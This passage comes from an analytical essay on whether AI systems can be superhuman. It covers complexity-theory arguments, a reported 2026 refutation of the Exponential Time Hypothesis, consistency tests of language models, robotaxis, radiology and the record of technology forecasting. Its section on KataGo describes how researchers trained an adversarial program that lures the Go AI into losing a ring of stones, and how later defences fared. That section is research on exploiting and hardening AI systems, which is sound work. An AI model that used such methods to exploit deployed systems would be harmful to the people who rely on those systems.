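Leonid Levin published a method in 1973 that comes close to a universal problem-solver. It works on any problem for which a program can check a proposed solution. The method runs every possible program at once, giving a program of length ℓ bits about 2^(−ℓ) of the computing time. It checks each program's output and stops at the first correct answer. If some program of ℓ bits solves the problem in time *t*, Levin's search solves it in roughly 2^ℓ × *t*, plus the time for checking, even if nobody knows that program exists.

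This is a remarkable theoretical result. The factor 2^ℓ depends on the program and not on the size of the problem, so on large enough problems Levin's search is as fast as the best possible method, to within a constant factor. In practice that constant is far too large. The search would take about 35 years to find a 40-bit program that runs in a millisecond. Every ten extra bits multiply the time by about a thousand, and useful programs are at least thousands of bits long.

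A 2023 theorem by Eran Malach is closer to current AI because it concerns next-token predictors, which extend a text one token at a time, as language models do. Malach proved that even a very simple predictor, with no hidden layers, can learn to approximate any function that a computer can compute efficiently, if its training texts include suitable intermediate steps.

Parity again shows why the steps help. For the string 1101, a worked example can keep a running answer after each bit: 1, 0, 0, 1. Each new symbol depends only on the one before it and the next bit, so there are four cases to learn. A learner that sees only final answers faces about two billion different 31-bit strings. (Malach's predictor would need still smaller steps, but the principle is the same.)

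But somebody has to supply the steps, which requires already knowing a procedure. The theorem therefore covers imitation. A machine that has learned a known procedure may carry it out faster and more reliably than any person, which is enough to be superhuman at arithmetic. Imitation would not have been enough for the Riemann hypothesis, because there was no worked solution to copy. Reinforcement learning can lead a model to useful steps of its own, but Malach's guarantee doesn't cover that.

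### Is human-like AI provably out of reach?

Some researchers think theory suggests the opposite. The most ambitious attempt to show this is *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues. They tried to prove that building human-like AI by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the time required grows faster than any polynomial (*n*², *n*³ and so on) in the size *n* of the situations involved. They concluded that any AI systems built in the near future are "at best decoys".

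The argument imagines an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has a perfect supply of data about what people do in various situations and any learning method she likes. Her goal is modest. For a situation *s*, let *B*ₛ be the set of behaviours that would count as human-like, out of all possible behaviours *B*. She needs a program *A*, no longer than some fixed limit, that satisfies

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*),

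where ε(*n*) may shrink as *n* grows, though not too fast. If 10 of 1,000 possible replies would be human-like, a random choice succeeds 1% of the time, and Ingenia's program has only to do a little better than that.

The proof then links her problem to another one, Perfect-vs-Chance. In this problem, you are given random examples of inputs with yes/no labels. Either a short program predicts the labels perfectly, or no short program does meaningfully better than guessing, and you have to tell which. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this is intractable under standard assumptions. But if Ingenia's method worked, she could solve the problem easily by giving the method the examples and testing the program it produced. If the program beat chance, the first case would hold, and otherwise the second. Van Rooij and colleagues therefore conclude that her method can't exist.

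Michael Guerzhoy, who in 2018 had taught students the slogan that success is guaranteed, argues that the formal proof addresses a different problem from the informal story. In the informal story, the data come from human behaviour. In the proof, they may come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, including the outputs of cryptographic functions. A method that fails on those outputs could still work on human behaviour, which is all Ingenia needs. Human behaviour is highly structured, so someone predicting a person's chess moves, for example, can rule out all the illegal ones.

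Guerzhoy supports this with a reductio. If "human-like behaviour" is replaced with "labels in ImageNet", a well-known collection of photographs, every line of the proof works as well as before, yet networks have learned to classify those photographs. The proof would even show that nobody can train a program to tell bright images from dark ones. He compares the mistake to calling a particular logic puzzle hard because puzzles of its type are hard in the worst case.

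A defender could say that people can follow any algorithm, including a cipher, so human behaviour must contain unlearnable parts. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads. With pen and paper, they write down intermediate steps, and if the data include those steps, the learning problem may become easy, much as in Malach's theorem. If the steps are missing from the data, the problem is hard but artificial.

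Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the paper's main conclusion. The paper still proves that no efficient method can learn from every source of data, but researchers already accepted that. Guerzhoy adds that he hasn't proved the opposite either. Nobody has shown that human behaviour is tractable to learn, or has the mathematical description of it needed to attempt a proof.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

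Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reach a similar conclusion by a different route in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their reasoning in steps, which come down to these:

1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
2. An emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour.
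3. The brain is a complex system, and nobody can model complex systems in a way that predicts them accurately.
4. Therefore human-level machine intelligence is impossible.

The case for the third step is partly statistical. Complex systems keep changing in ways that depend on their whole history, so averages of their past behaviour predict their future behaviour poorly. Landgrebe and Smith infer that language has no fixed distribution from which to draw adequate training data.

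William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher, objects mainly to Landgrebe and Smith's use of the word "impossible". They compare their claim to the proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. That proof derives a contradiction from the assumption that such a program exists, but Landgrebe and Smith derive no such contradiction. They survey today's mathematical methods and find them inadequate, which leaves open the possibility of new ones. They rely on the authority of physicists such as Feynman and Heisenberg for the claim that no new methods will come.

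Rapaport also argues that nobody needs a perfect model. People get by in a complicated world with partial and often mistaken models of it, and a machine only has to fall somewhere within the range of human ability. It doesn't have to work as a brain does if it produces similar results. He is persuasive on these points. The book also says that nobody could begin to collect the data for a network that responds appropriately throughout any conversation. Rapaport could already answer in 2023 that ChatGPT arguably did respond that way, regardless of how much it understood.

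The remark about training data is more convincing than the proof, because practice on old cases misleads a learner when the rules change, as in the counter game. But this is a reason to expect trouble on particular tasks, such as running a company, and people face the same trouble.

### What fell with the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Many arguments that a task is hard for every possible algorithm depend on a conjecture about some standard problem. In October 2026, one of the most widely used of these conjectures turned out to be false.

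The standard problem is 3-SAT. One example is to decide whether any choice of true or false for A, B, C and D satisfies all three of these conditions: (A or B or not C), (not A or C or D), (not B or not C or not D). Setting A true, B false and D true satisfies them all. With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ choices to try. According to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, the best randomised method in August 2026 took about 1.307ⁿ steps. For 100 variables, that is about 4 × 10¹¹ steps, compared with about 10³⁰ for trying every choice.

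In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that every method takes at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed *c* above zero. If it is true, researchers might still lower the base from 1.307 to 1.3 or even 1.01, but the growth would remain exponential. Under SETH, a stronger version for formulas with longer conditions, the possible savings over 2ⁿ shrink to zero as the conditions get longer.

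Models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted both. Anthropic states in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, with 14 million tokens of output and no human input. A month after the announcements, Cook (2026) pointed readers to a simpler argument in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). For *n* variables and *m* conditions it is

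(*n* + *m*)^O(1) × 2^O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*),

where O hides constant factors. The quantity multiplying *n* in the exponent, log log *n* / √log *n*, shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so no fixed *c* can be right. But it shrinks extraordinarily slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and the hidden constant set to 1, it equals 1 at *n* = 65,536, which means no saving at all. It is still 0.66 when *n* is 2^100.

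The actual constants are worse. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm just tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and conditions, more than any computer could hold. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the methods engineers already use for such problems.

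| Hardness argument | After the refutation |
|---|---|
| No much faster way to find *k* mutual acquaintances in a network than checking every group of *k* | Loses its support, which was ETH |
| No much faster way to find two perpendicular vectors in a long list than comparing nearly every pair | Loses its support, which was SETH |
| Subset Sum and the travelling salesman problem take exponential time | No new algorithm; the best still take about 2^(*n*/2) and 2ⁿ steps |
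| Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable | Unaffected; it does not rest on ETH |
| Nobody can learn AES from examples | Unaffected at any realistic size |
| No free lunch; ceilings set by noise | Unaffected; these need no conjecture |

As Fortnow notes, the conclusions that lost their support may still be true, but they now need a different justification. The same applies to any result that training a certain kind of network takes exponential time, if its proof assumed ETH. Because experts had relied on ETH for 27 years, the episode should also slightly lower confidence in other unproved conjectures, including those behind cryptography.

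The larger question of P versus NP is still open. NP is the class of yes/no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof of "yes", and P is the class it can quickly solve. Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Checking a list of 300 is easy, but nobody knows how to find such a group significantly faster than by trying every group of 300.

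If P equalled NP, and the algorithms were fast in practice, something close to the learner claim would follow for prediction tasks. A computer could quickly find the smallest circuit that fits a set of examples, and the sample bound would guarantee that the circuit generalises. Every rule with a small circuit would then be learnable, including ciphers. Most specialists think P and NP are different, and Fortnow tells readers not to expect AI to settle the question soon. But he also writes that he is running out of real-world problems, apart from breaking codes, that would still need P = NP. If he is right, most of the short rules that are out of a learner's reach in theory are ones that people designed to be hard.

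## Is a machine that beats the champion superhuman at the whole task?

Whether a machine is superhuman depends on which kind of performance is measured. A match against a champion measures average performance, which is how often the machine wins from positions that come up in ordinary play. Worst-case performance is how well it does in the situations that suit it least, including those an opponent sets up deliberately. Consistency is whether it gets the same thing right on every attempt, even when somebody rewords the question. A machine can beat everyone on average and still do terribly in the worst case.

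Imagine a Go program that wins 99.5% of its games unless one unusual kind of position arises, in which case it wins only 2%. If that position turns up in one ordinary game in 200, the program's overall win rate is

0.995 × 0.995 + 0.005 × 0.02 ≈ 99%.

Suppose a program wins 2% of games in which a particular position arises and 99.5% of all others. If the position arises in 0.5% of ordinary games, the program wins about 99% of ordinary games overall, which is a lead of about 800 points under the Elo formula. But against an opponent who can bring about the position in 95% of games, the same program wins only 0.05 × 0.995 + 0.95 × 0.02 ≈ 7%. Self-play provides little training signal for correcting the weakness, because eliminating it would raise the program's win rate in ordinary games by only half a percentage point.

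### The attack on KataGo

KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, had a weakness much like this. Wang, Gleave and colleagues found it by training a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). The adversary started from random weights and learned much as AlphaZero did, except that it played a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. During its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary first played older, weaker versions and moved to stronger ones as it started to win.

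The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games, but only when KataGo played with little or no look-ahead. The researchers blocked the trick with a hand-written rule and trained again. The second adversary lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games with ten million simulations per move, which would take over an hour a move on a high-end home computer. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often collapsed one move before it lost the ring.

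The adversary plays Go so poorly that amateurs beat it, yet it beats KataGo. KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat amateurs. No set of Elo ratings can describe this cycle, because each player would need a higher rating than the one it beats.

People can copy the winning strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned it from the adversary's game records and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server without computer help. Pelrine even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo since 2019, apparently without noticing the weakness.

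### Attempts at defence

In December 2022 KataGo's developers changed its training so that a small share of its self-play games, 0.08% at first, started from positions in which a ring was forming. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after more training it won 47% of games against the patched program at 4,096 simulations per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. For the first of these, an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. For the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, because a network built from small local detectors might be unable to follow a ring around the board.

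| Defence | KataGo-style program's simulations per move | Best new attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | 4,096 | 97% |
| Ring positions in training (December 2023) | 4,096 | 65% |
| More such positions (May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder, and deeper search helped too. *Beyond the Board*, the team's own summary, reports that the attacker won only 27% of games against the December 2023 network when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations. Each trained defence also worked well against the attacks used to train it, but a newly trained attacker usually found a slightly different ring that worked. Human players find all these rings about equally easy to handle, so the networks had evidently not learned the general idea that amateurs pick up. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play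 is the cause, because a program whose only opponent shares its habits is unlikely to explore such positions.

KataGo's release notes from May 2026 describe experimental support for training transformers, and by that summer the project had released a transformer network. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, from a company that sells Go analysis, reports significantly stronger play and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. The ring attack may still work, however. The 2024 experiment gives little reason to expect a transformer alone to stop it, and nobody seems to have published an attack on the new network.

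In July 2026 the Korean champion Shin Jin-seo, given a two-stone head start, beat KataGo by two games to one. Seoul Shinmun's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’* (2026) reports that he did it by avoiding fights and securing territory, which is an ordinary way to play. So in normal Go, one of the best human players needs about two stones to compete with KataGo, while Pelrine could give an earlier version nine stones and win with the ring. KataGo is superhuman against opponents who try to play good Go, but opponents may play any legal move, and the 2022 version was not superhuman against people who knew how to use the ring.

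This counts against the claim that a flexible learner can master any bounded task, because Go is about as bounded as a task can be. The failure to generalise doesn't prove that no learner could do better, and Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a much wider range of attacks.

### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

Language models have weak spots that show up even when no opponent is looking for them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four, and those in each group differ only in details such as names or layout.

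The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times. They measured consistency as the chance that a model would get all four versions right four times each. Suppose a model answers three versions correctly on all six tries and the fourth on five. There are 15 ways to choose four of its six answers to the fourth version, and only five of them avoid the mistake, so one wrong answer in 24 lowers the model's score for that group from 1 to 1/3.

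On a single try, the five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right. Their average on the consistency measure was 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on one try and 92.4% for consistency. If its mistakes had fallen at random, it would have answered correctly sixteen times in a row only about 0.978¹⁶ ≈ 70% of the time. Its consistency score was much higher because its mistakes were concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. These mistakes are more like KataGo's repeatable failure against the ring than like careless slips. Across all the models, roughly half the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

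Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, mainly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. Extra reasoning did little to reduce these errors. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at high effort instead of low, its consistency rose by 42 percentage points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but by only three on vision. In one group of spatial questions that differed only slightly, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while the other three versions caused hardly any trouble.

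The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already gotten wrong, so these figures are not error rates for everyday use. But they do show that a high score on one try can hide questions a model reliably fails.

### Which roads count as driving?

The rules of Go set the limits of the task, but somebody has to choose those limits for driving. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports on more than 270 million miles that Waymo's driverless taxis drove up to June 2026. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

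On 11 November, California barred the same cars from its freeways. The state's motor vehicle department called their freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety", as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones, and one had tried to get past police who were holding back traffic. Waymo says that nobody was hurt. It then paused freeway rides nationwide but kept its taxis running on city streets. It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban*).

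The safety figure and the ban are compatible. Suppose one mile in 100,000 passes a construction closure, and on those miles a driverless car is fifty times as likely to injure somebody as a human driver is on an average mile. Its overall injury-crash rate would rise only from 18% to about 18.05% of the human rate. A car that enters a closed lane without hurting anyone would not change the figure.

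The comparison also uses typical drivers, some of whom are drunk or half asleep. Waymo's cars are much safer than the average driver on the roads where they operate, which is a large public benefit. To be superhuman at driving, they would have to be safer than the best drivers, including on freeways.

### Reading a scan and being a radiologist

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should "stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten.

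The best evidence on one part of that work comes from a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of breast screening (Gommers and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). In the usual kind, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, software marked suspicious areas and rated each scan for risk, and the rating determined whether one or two radiologists read it.

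Screening with the software caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the usual method, and produced no more false alarms. Interim results had shown a 44% cut in radiologists' reading work. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common, but that difference could be due to chance. That rate matters because detecting more cancers helps patients only if some of those cancers would otherwise have harmed them.

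This is a success for AI, but it doesn't confirm Hinton's forecast, because a radiologist still read every scan. The trial compared radiologists using the software with radiologists working without it, and did not test the software alone. Even a program that read every mammogram better than any radiologist would not be doing a radiologist's whole job, which also includes choosing scans, advising surgeons and taking tissue samples. In 2025 the New York Times reported that the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than when Hinton made his forecast. Hinton told the Times that he had been talking only about image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

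### A fair comparison with people

People have blind spots too. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to look for lung nodules in scans. One scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of a typical nodule, and 20 of the radiologists did not report seeing it.

People might also do badly on a test of consistency. In Humanity's First Exam, individuals answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, less than the top models scored on one try, even though the researchers had kept only questions that at least three of four people solved. Kelly and colleagues did not ask people to answer repeatedly or try the reworded versions. If human mistakes fell at random, people would give sixteen correct answers in a row about 21% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, since people's mistakes also cluster on particular questions.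 On questions about values, which have no right answer, people give the same answer to different wordings about 85% of the time, according to the *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026). One model did so about 90% of the time, and the other eight always did.

It would be unreasonable to call a machine superhuman only if it never fails. But people and machines fail at different things. In Humanity's First Exam, the categories people found hardest tended to be the easiest for models. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models struggled to count objects in pictures. A test will favor people if it is made of questions that trip up models, and models if it is made of mental arithmetic. A fairer test would use cases sampled from the work itself, or questions chosen by searching equally hard for the weaknesses of people and models.

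It is difficult in practice to search for a professional's weaknesses as thoroughly as for KataGo's. The adversary could play a frozen copy of KataGo as often as it needed, but no professional would sit through that many games, and one who had lost two or three rings of stones would start watching for the attack. Learning from a few defeats helps make people hard to exploit. A fair match should therefore let the person adapt and let the machine's developers update it as quickly as they realistically can.

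The comparison should also consider how many machines share a weakness. A fault in the software that handles construction zones can affect a whole fleet, unlike one driver's bad habit. A successful repair can also reach the whole fleet, whereas each new human driver has to learn the lesson separately.

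## Is "it proved easier before" a sound inductive argument?

The track-record argument relies on flight, spaceflight and Go, a handful of goals that prominent people dismissed and engineers then reached. How well such cases support a forecast depends on how they were chosen. If a case becomes famous only because it ended in success, famous cases can't show how often dismissed goals succeed. Without that frequency, we can't use the track record to conclude that human-level cognition will *probably* prove easier than experts think.

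### A book about experts who were wrong

Suppose experts have dismissed 1,000 technical goals as impossible or hopelessly remote, and people later achieved either 50 of them or 500. Someone writing a book about mistaken experts needs 20 good stories and could easily find them in either case. Readers of the book therefore learn almost nothing about whether the success rate was 5% or 50%.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes this exact:

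odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the evidence if 500 succeeded / chance of the evidence if 50 succeeded)

The evidence here is a book with 20 true stories. The probability of such a book is close to 1 in both histories, so the ratio of the two probabilities is about 1 and the odds stay about the same.

Now suppose somebody draws 20 of the 1,000 goals at random and finds that 8 succeeded. The estimated success rate is 8/20 = 40%, with a standard 95% interval of about 22% to 61%. If 500 of the 1,000 goals had succeeded, the chance of drawing exactly 8 successes would be about 12%. If only 50 had, it would be less than two in a million. The sample contains fewer successes than the book, but we can use it to tell these two cases apart because it also contains 12 failures.

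The book does set a minimum success rate. If 20 of 1,000 dismissed goals succeeded, the rate is at least 2%. But nobody has a list of all the goals experts have dismissed, so even the minimum is vague.

### Rutherford, Fermi and what they prove

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice*, and Eliezer Yudkowsky both cite failed forecasts to argue for taking advanced AI seriously. Two of their cases concern nuclear energy. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading authority on the atom, called the idea of harnessing atomic energy "moonshine". By Ord's account, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom sets off others, the next morning. In 1939 Enrico Fermi told Szilard that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility", and in December 1942 he oversaw the first one. Their third case is Wilbur Wright's private guess that human flight was fifty years away.

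Neither Ord nor Yudkowsky draws the track-record argument's conclusion. Ord accepts that people should take eminent scientists seriously when they flatly deny that something can be done, but he thinks such denials have been wrong too often for anyone to stake human survival on them. Yudkowsky thinks a technology can look decades away to nearly everyone until the leading project has finished it, and he notes that most of the world learned of atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima. Both conclusions require only that experts are sometimes badly wrong.

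Michael Aird, who largely agrees with both, examined how strong the cases are as evidence in *Failures in technology forecasting?* (2020). Several of his doubts come from Ord's own footnotes. Rutherford's remark had annoyed Szilard into looking for a way to do what Rutherford called impossible, so it was no coincidence that the dates were close. The exact timing of Szilard's idea is subject to some debate, as is whether Rutherford was deliberately hiding a possible weapon. When someone asked Fermi what he meant by "remote", he said ten percent, and the physicist Isidor Rabi replied that ten percent is not remote if we may die of it.

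Fermi's 10% estimate matters because events given a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten. If a perfectly calibrated expert gives ten independent inventions a 10% chance each, the chance that at least one arrives is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Someone looking for blunders in that expert's record will probably find what looks like one, even though the forecasts were sound.

Aird also points out that the bomb surprised the public partly because governments hid it. Harry Truman learned of the project only when he became president. In 2020 Aird contrasted this secrecy with the openness of AI research, but the contrast is weaker now that companies announce results from models they have not released.

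Aird's more serious objection is about sampling. Four cases (he counts nuclear engineering as a whole as the fourth) are very few, but he worries more about how Ord and Yudkowsky found them. They probably looked for failures that suited their point, or already knew some. Aird guesses that four such cases would be about as easy to find if experts' technology forecasts were right 99% of the time as if they were right 1% of the time. He also finds it a little suspicious that Ord, Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Stuart Russell all used the same murky examples. Clear examples may be rare, or the three may simply have read one another.

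One reader of the post objected that Szilard's annoyance makes the episode a better example of unpredictability, since Rutherford could hardly have expected his dismissal to prompt the discovery. Another pointed out that even if Fermi meant ten percent, he still thought a chain reaction was probably impossible only a few years before he produced one. Someone who hears "remote possibility" will be misled, whatever number the speaker has in mind.

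These replies are fair and enough for Ord's purpose. If experts' verdicts of "impossible" were right 99.9% of the time, 1,000 verdicts would contain about one mistake, and the chance of four or more would be about 2%. So a few well-documented mistakes are strong evidence against treating "impossible" as near-certain, but they don't show whether such verdicts are right 95% of the time or half the time.

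Another reader argued that hand-picked cases can be informative if the set they come from is small. Suppose history contains 100 important technologies, including aeroplanes and nuclear weapons. Then at least 2% of important technologies surprised almost everyone. If both are among the top 20, the figure for that group is at least 10%. This answers the complaint about selection well, because it supplies the total number of cases, which the book of anecdotes lacks. But the set includes only technologies that arrived, so the figure estimates how often such technologies come as a surprise. It doesn't estimate the chance that a particular goal will be reached.

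### Goals that came late or never

Problems that proved harder than expected are missing from the anecdotes but easy to find. In 1955 Homi Bhabha, the physicist who presided over the United Nations' first conference on peaceful atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to control fusion within two decades. Seventy years later, no power station ran on it. In 2022 a laser experiment in California got more energy out of fusion fuel than the lasers delivered to it, but the lasers drew about a hundred times that output from the grid.

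Supersonic travel failed in a different way. Concorde carried paying passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, so the engineering worked. But it burned a lot of fuel, and its sonic boom kept it from flying at full speed over most land. Only two airlines bought it, and more than twenty years after its last flight, no other aircraft had served its routes at that speed.

Experts expected both of these to succeed, so they are evidence against a general faith in technology, but they are not direct evidence about goals that experts dismissed. That evidence has to come from cases like the dynamite rainmakers whom Newcomb recalled, or the two chemists who announced in 1989 that they had produced fusion in a jar at room temperature. Most physicists soon dismissed the chemists' claim, and nobody has made the process work reliably since.

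| | Reached | Late or never |
|---|---|---|
| Eminent experts dismissed it | Aeroplanes, nuclear energy | Rain from dynamite, fusion in a jar |
| Prominent forecasters expected it | Satellite broadcasts to homes, computers throughout business | Fusion power stations, routine supersonic travel, human hibernation |

The track-record argument uses only the top left cell. A success rate for dismissed goals would require a count of the whole top row.

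Luke Muehlhauser, who has studied the history of long-range forecasting, writes in *Futurism's Track Record* that he has the impression that elite opinion tends to underestimate what is technically feasible, while futurists tend to be too optimistic about dates and about whether feasible technologies will make commercial sense. Both could easily be true. If so, past underestimates of what is feasible are no reason to move futurists' predicted dates earlier. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko agrees in *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* that forecasts are generally far too optimistic, but he lists mobile phones and computers among the exceptions.

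### Scoring whole lists of forecasts

Scoring every item on a list of predictions written in advance avoids the selection effect. The best-known such list comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener that named 100 innovations as very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002) reports in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* that fewer than half arrived in time.

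*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how Albright got that result. Eight experts rated each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?", and about 45% had an average rating high enough to count as accurate. The experts gave the best ratings to forecasts about cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts and lasers. The worst-rated forecasts included human hibernation for months or years, and nuclear explosives for digging and mining.

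Kahn and Wiener seem to have been overconfident rather than just listing possibilities. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the claims. They called a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Muehlhauser takes this to mean odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or chances between 17% and 83%. The items on the main list were supposed to be likelier, so each should have had a chance above 83%. On that reading, they expected at least 83 successes and got about 45.

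Military forecasters seem to have done better. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, took 81 predictions for about 2020 from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed, with partial credit for near misses. The average score was 0.76 overall, 0.87 for predictions about gathering and handling information, and 0.65 for those about physical things such as weapons, vehicles and armour. Albright found a similar gap, with about 80% of the computing and communication forecasts correct and under half in all other fields. He suspects that the steady fall in the cost of computing was already visible in 1967 and made those forecasts easier.

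The military score depends on generous rules. Kott and Perconti counted a working system that had passed its tests as a success even if no army used it, and they removed the "ifs" that forecasters had attached to their predictions before scoring them. They did not count technologies that arrived but that nobody on their list had predicted, which they call perhaps the most profound limitation of such studies. This is a serious gap for the track-record argument, because an invention that nobody foresaw is the clearest case of technology exceeding expectations.

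By contrast, a team that included Carie Mullins found that only 14% of technology forecasts made eleven or more years ahead succeeded. Most of the difference probably comes from the scoring. The team counted a forecast as a success only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. A device predicted in 1990 for 2010 had to appear between 2004 and 2016. If it appeared in 2000, the team would count a miss, but Kott and Perconti would count a success because they asked only whether it existed by the deadline.

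*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) found that forecasters overestimated the wait for a technology about as often as they underestimated it. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) examined 423 forecasts made at least ten years ahead, in fields from energy to population, and again found errors in both directions equally often.

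| Study | Forecasts | Accuracy | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 from 1967, for 2000 | About 45% | Too optimistic |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 from the 1990s, mostly for 2020 | 76%, with partial credit | Not measured |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology, various horizons | 14% at eleven years or more | Too early and too late equally often |
| Mullins | 423, at least ten years ahead | Better than uninformed guesses | Too early and too late equally often |

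The even split in the last two rows probably makes technological progress look faster than it was. Mullins calculates each error by comparing the forecast date with the date of the event, so the average leaves out forecasts of events that still haven't happened. For example, it excludes a forecast of human hibernation by 2000, which was too optimistic by at least a quarter of a century.

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) is an older study that bears more directly on whether sceptics do worse than enthusiasts. It compared American predictions from those fifty years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions of no change did about as well as predictions of change, whereas they should have done worse if technology regularly beat expectations. Expertise barely improved accuracy, which is some reason to distrust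 experts but no evidence that they err mainly by being too pessimistic.

All these hit rates deserve caution. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, concluded that we can learn very little from past forecasting exercises. Forecasters seldom said how confident they were, nobody knows how hard their questions were, and many forecasts are too vague to score. One forecast from 1964 was that "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" would exist by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that beats people at chess would count. If so, Deep Blue fulfilled the forecast three years early. Still, of the four studies with evidence on whether technology arrives sooner or later than forecasters expect, none found a general tendency for it to arrive sooner.

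### A reason instead of a longer list

The induction would be much stronger if there were a reason why experts tend to be too pessimistic about goals of a certain type. Gwern Branwen's *Technology Forecasting* proposes one. A technology needs only one route to work, but sceptics pick a single route, notice a step that looks very unlikely, and conclude that the goal is out of reach. If five independent routes each have a 20% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Newcomb made roughly this mistake when he ruled out large flying machines by reasoning about enlarged copies of a single model.

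The calculation assumes that the five routes are independent. If they all need the same missing component, and that component has a 20% chance of ever working, the overall chance can't exceed 20% however many routes there are. Aeroplane designers had several kinds of wing, engine and control to choose from, but we can't infer from that whether human-level cognition has several separate routes or whether they all depend on solving the same problem.

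### Choosing a reference class

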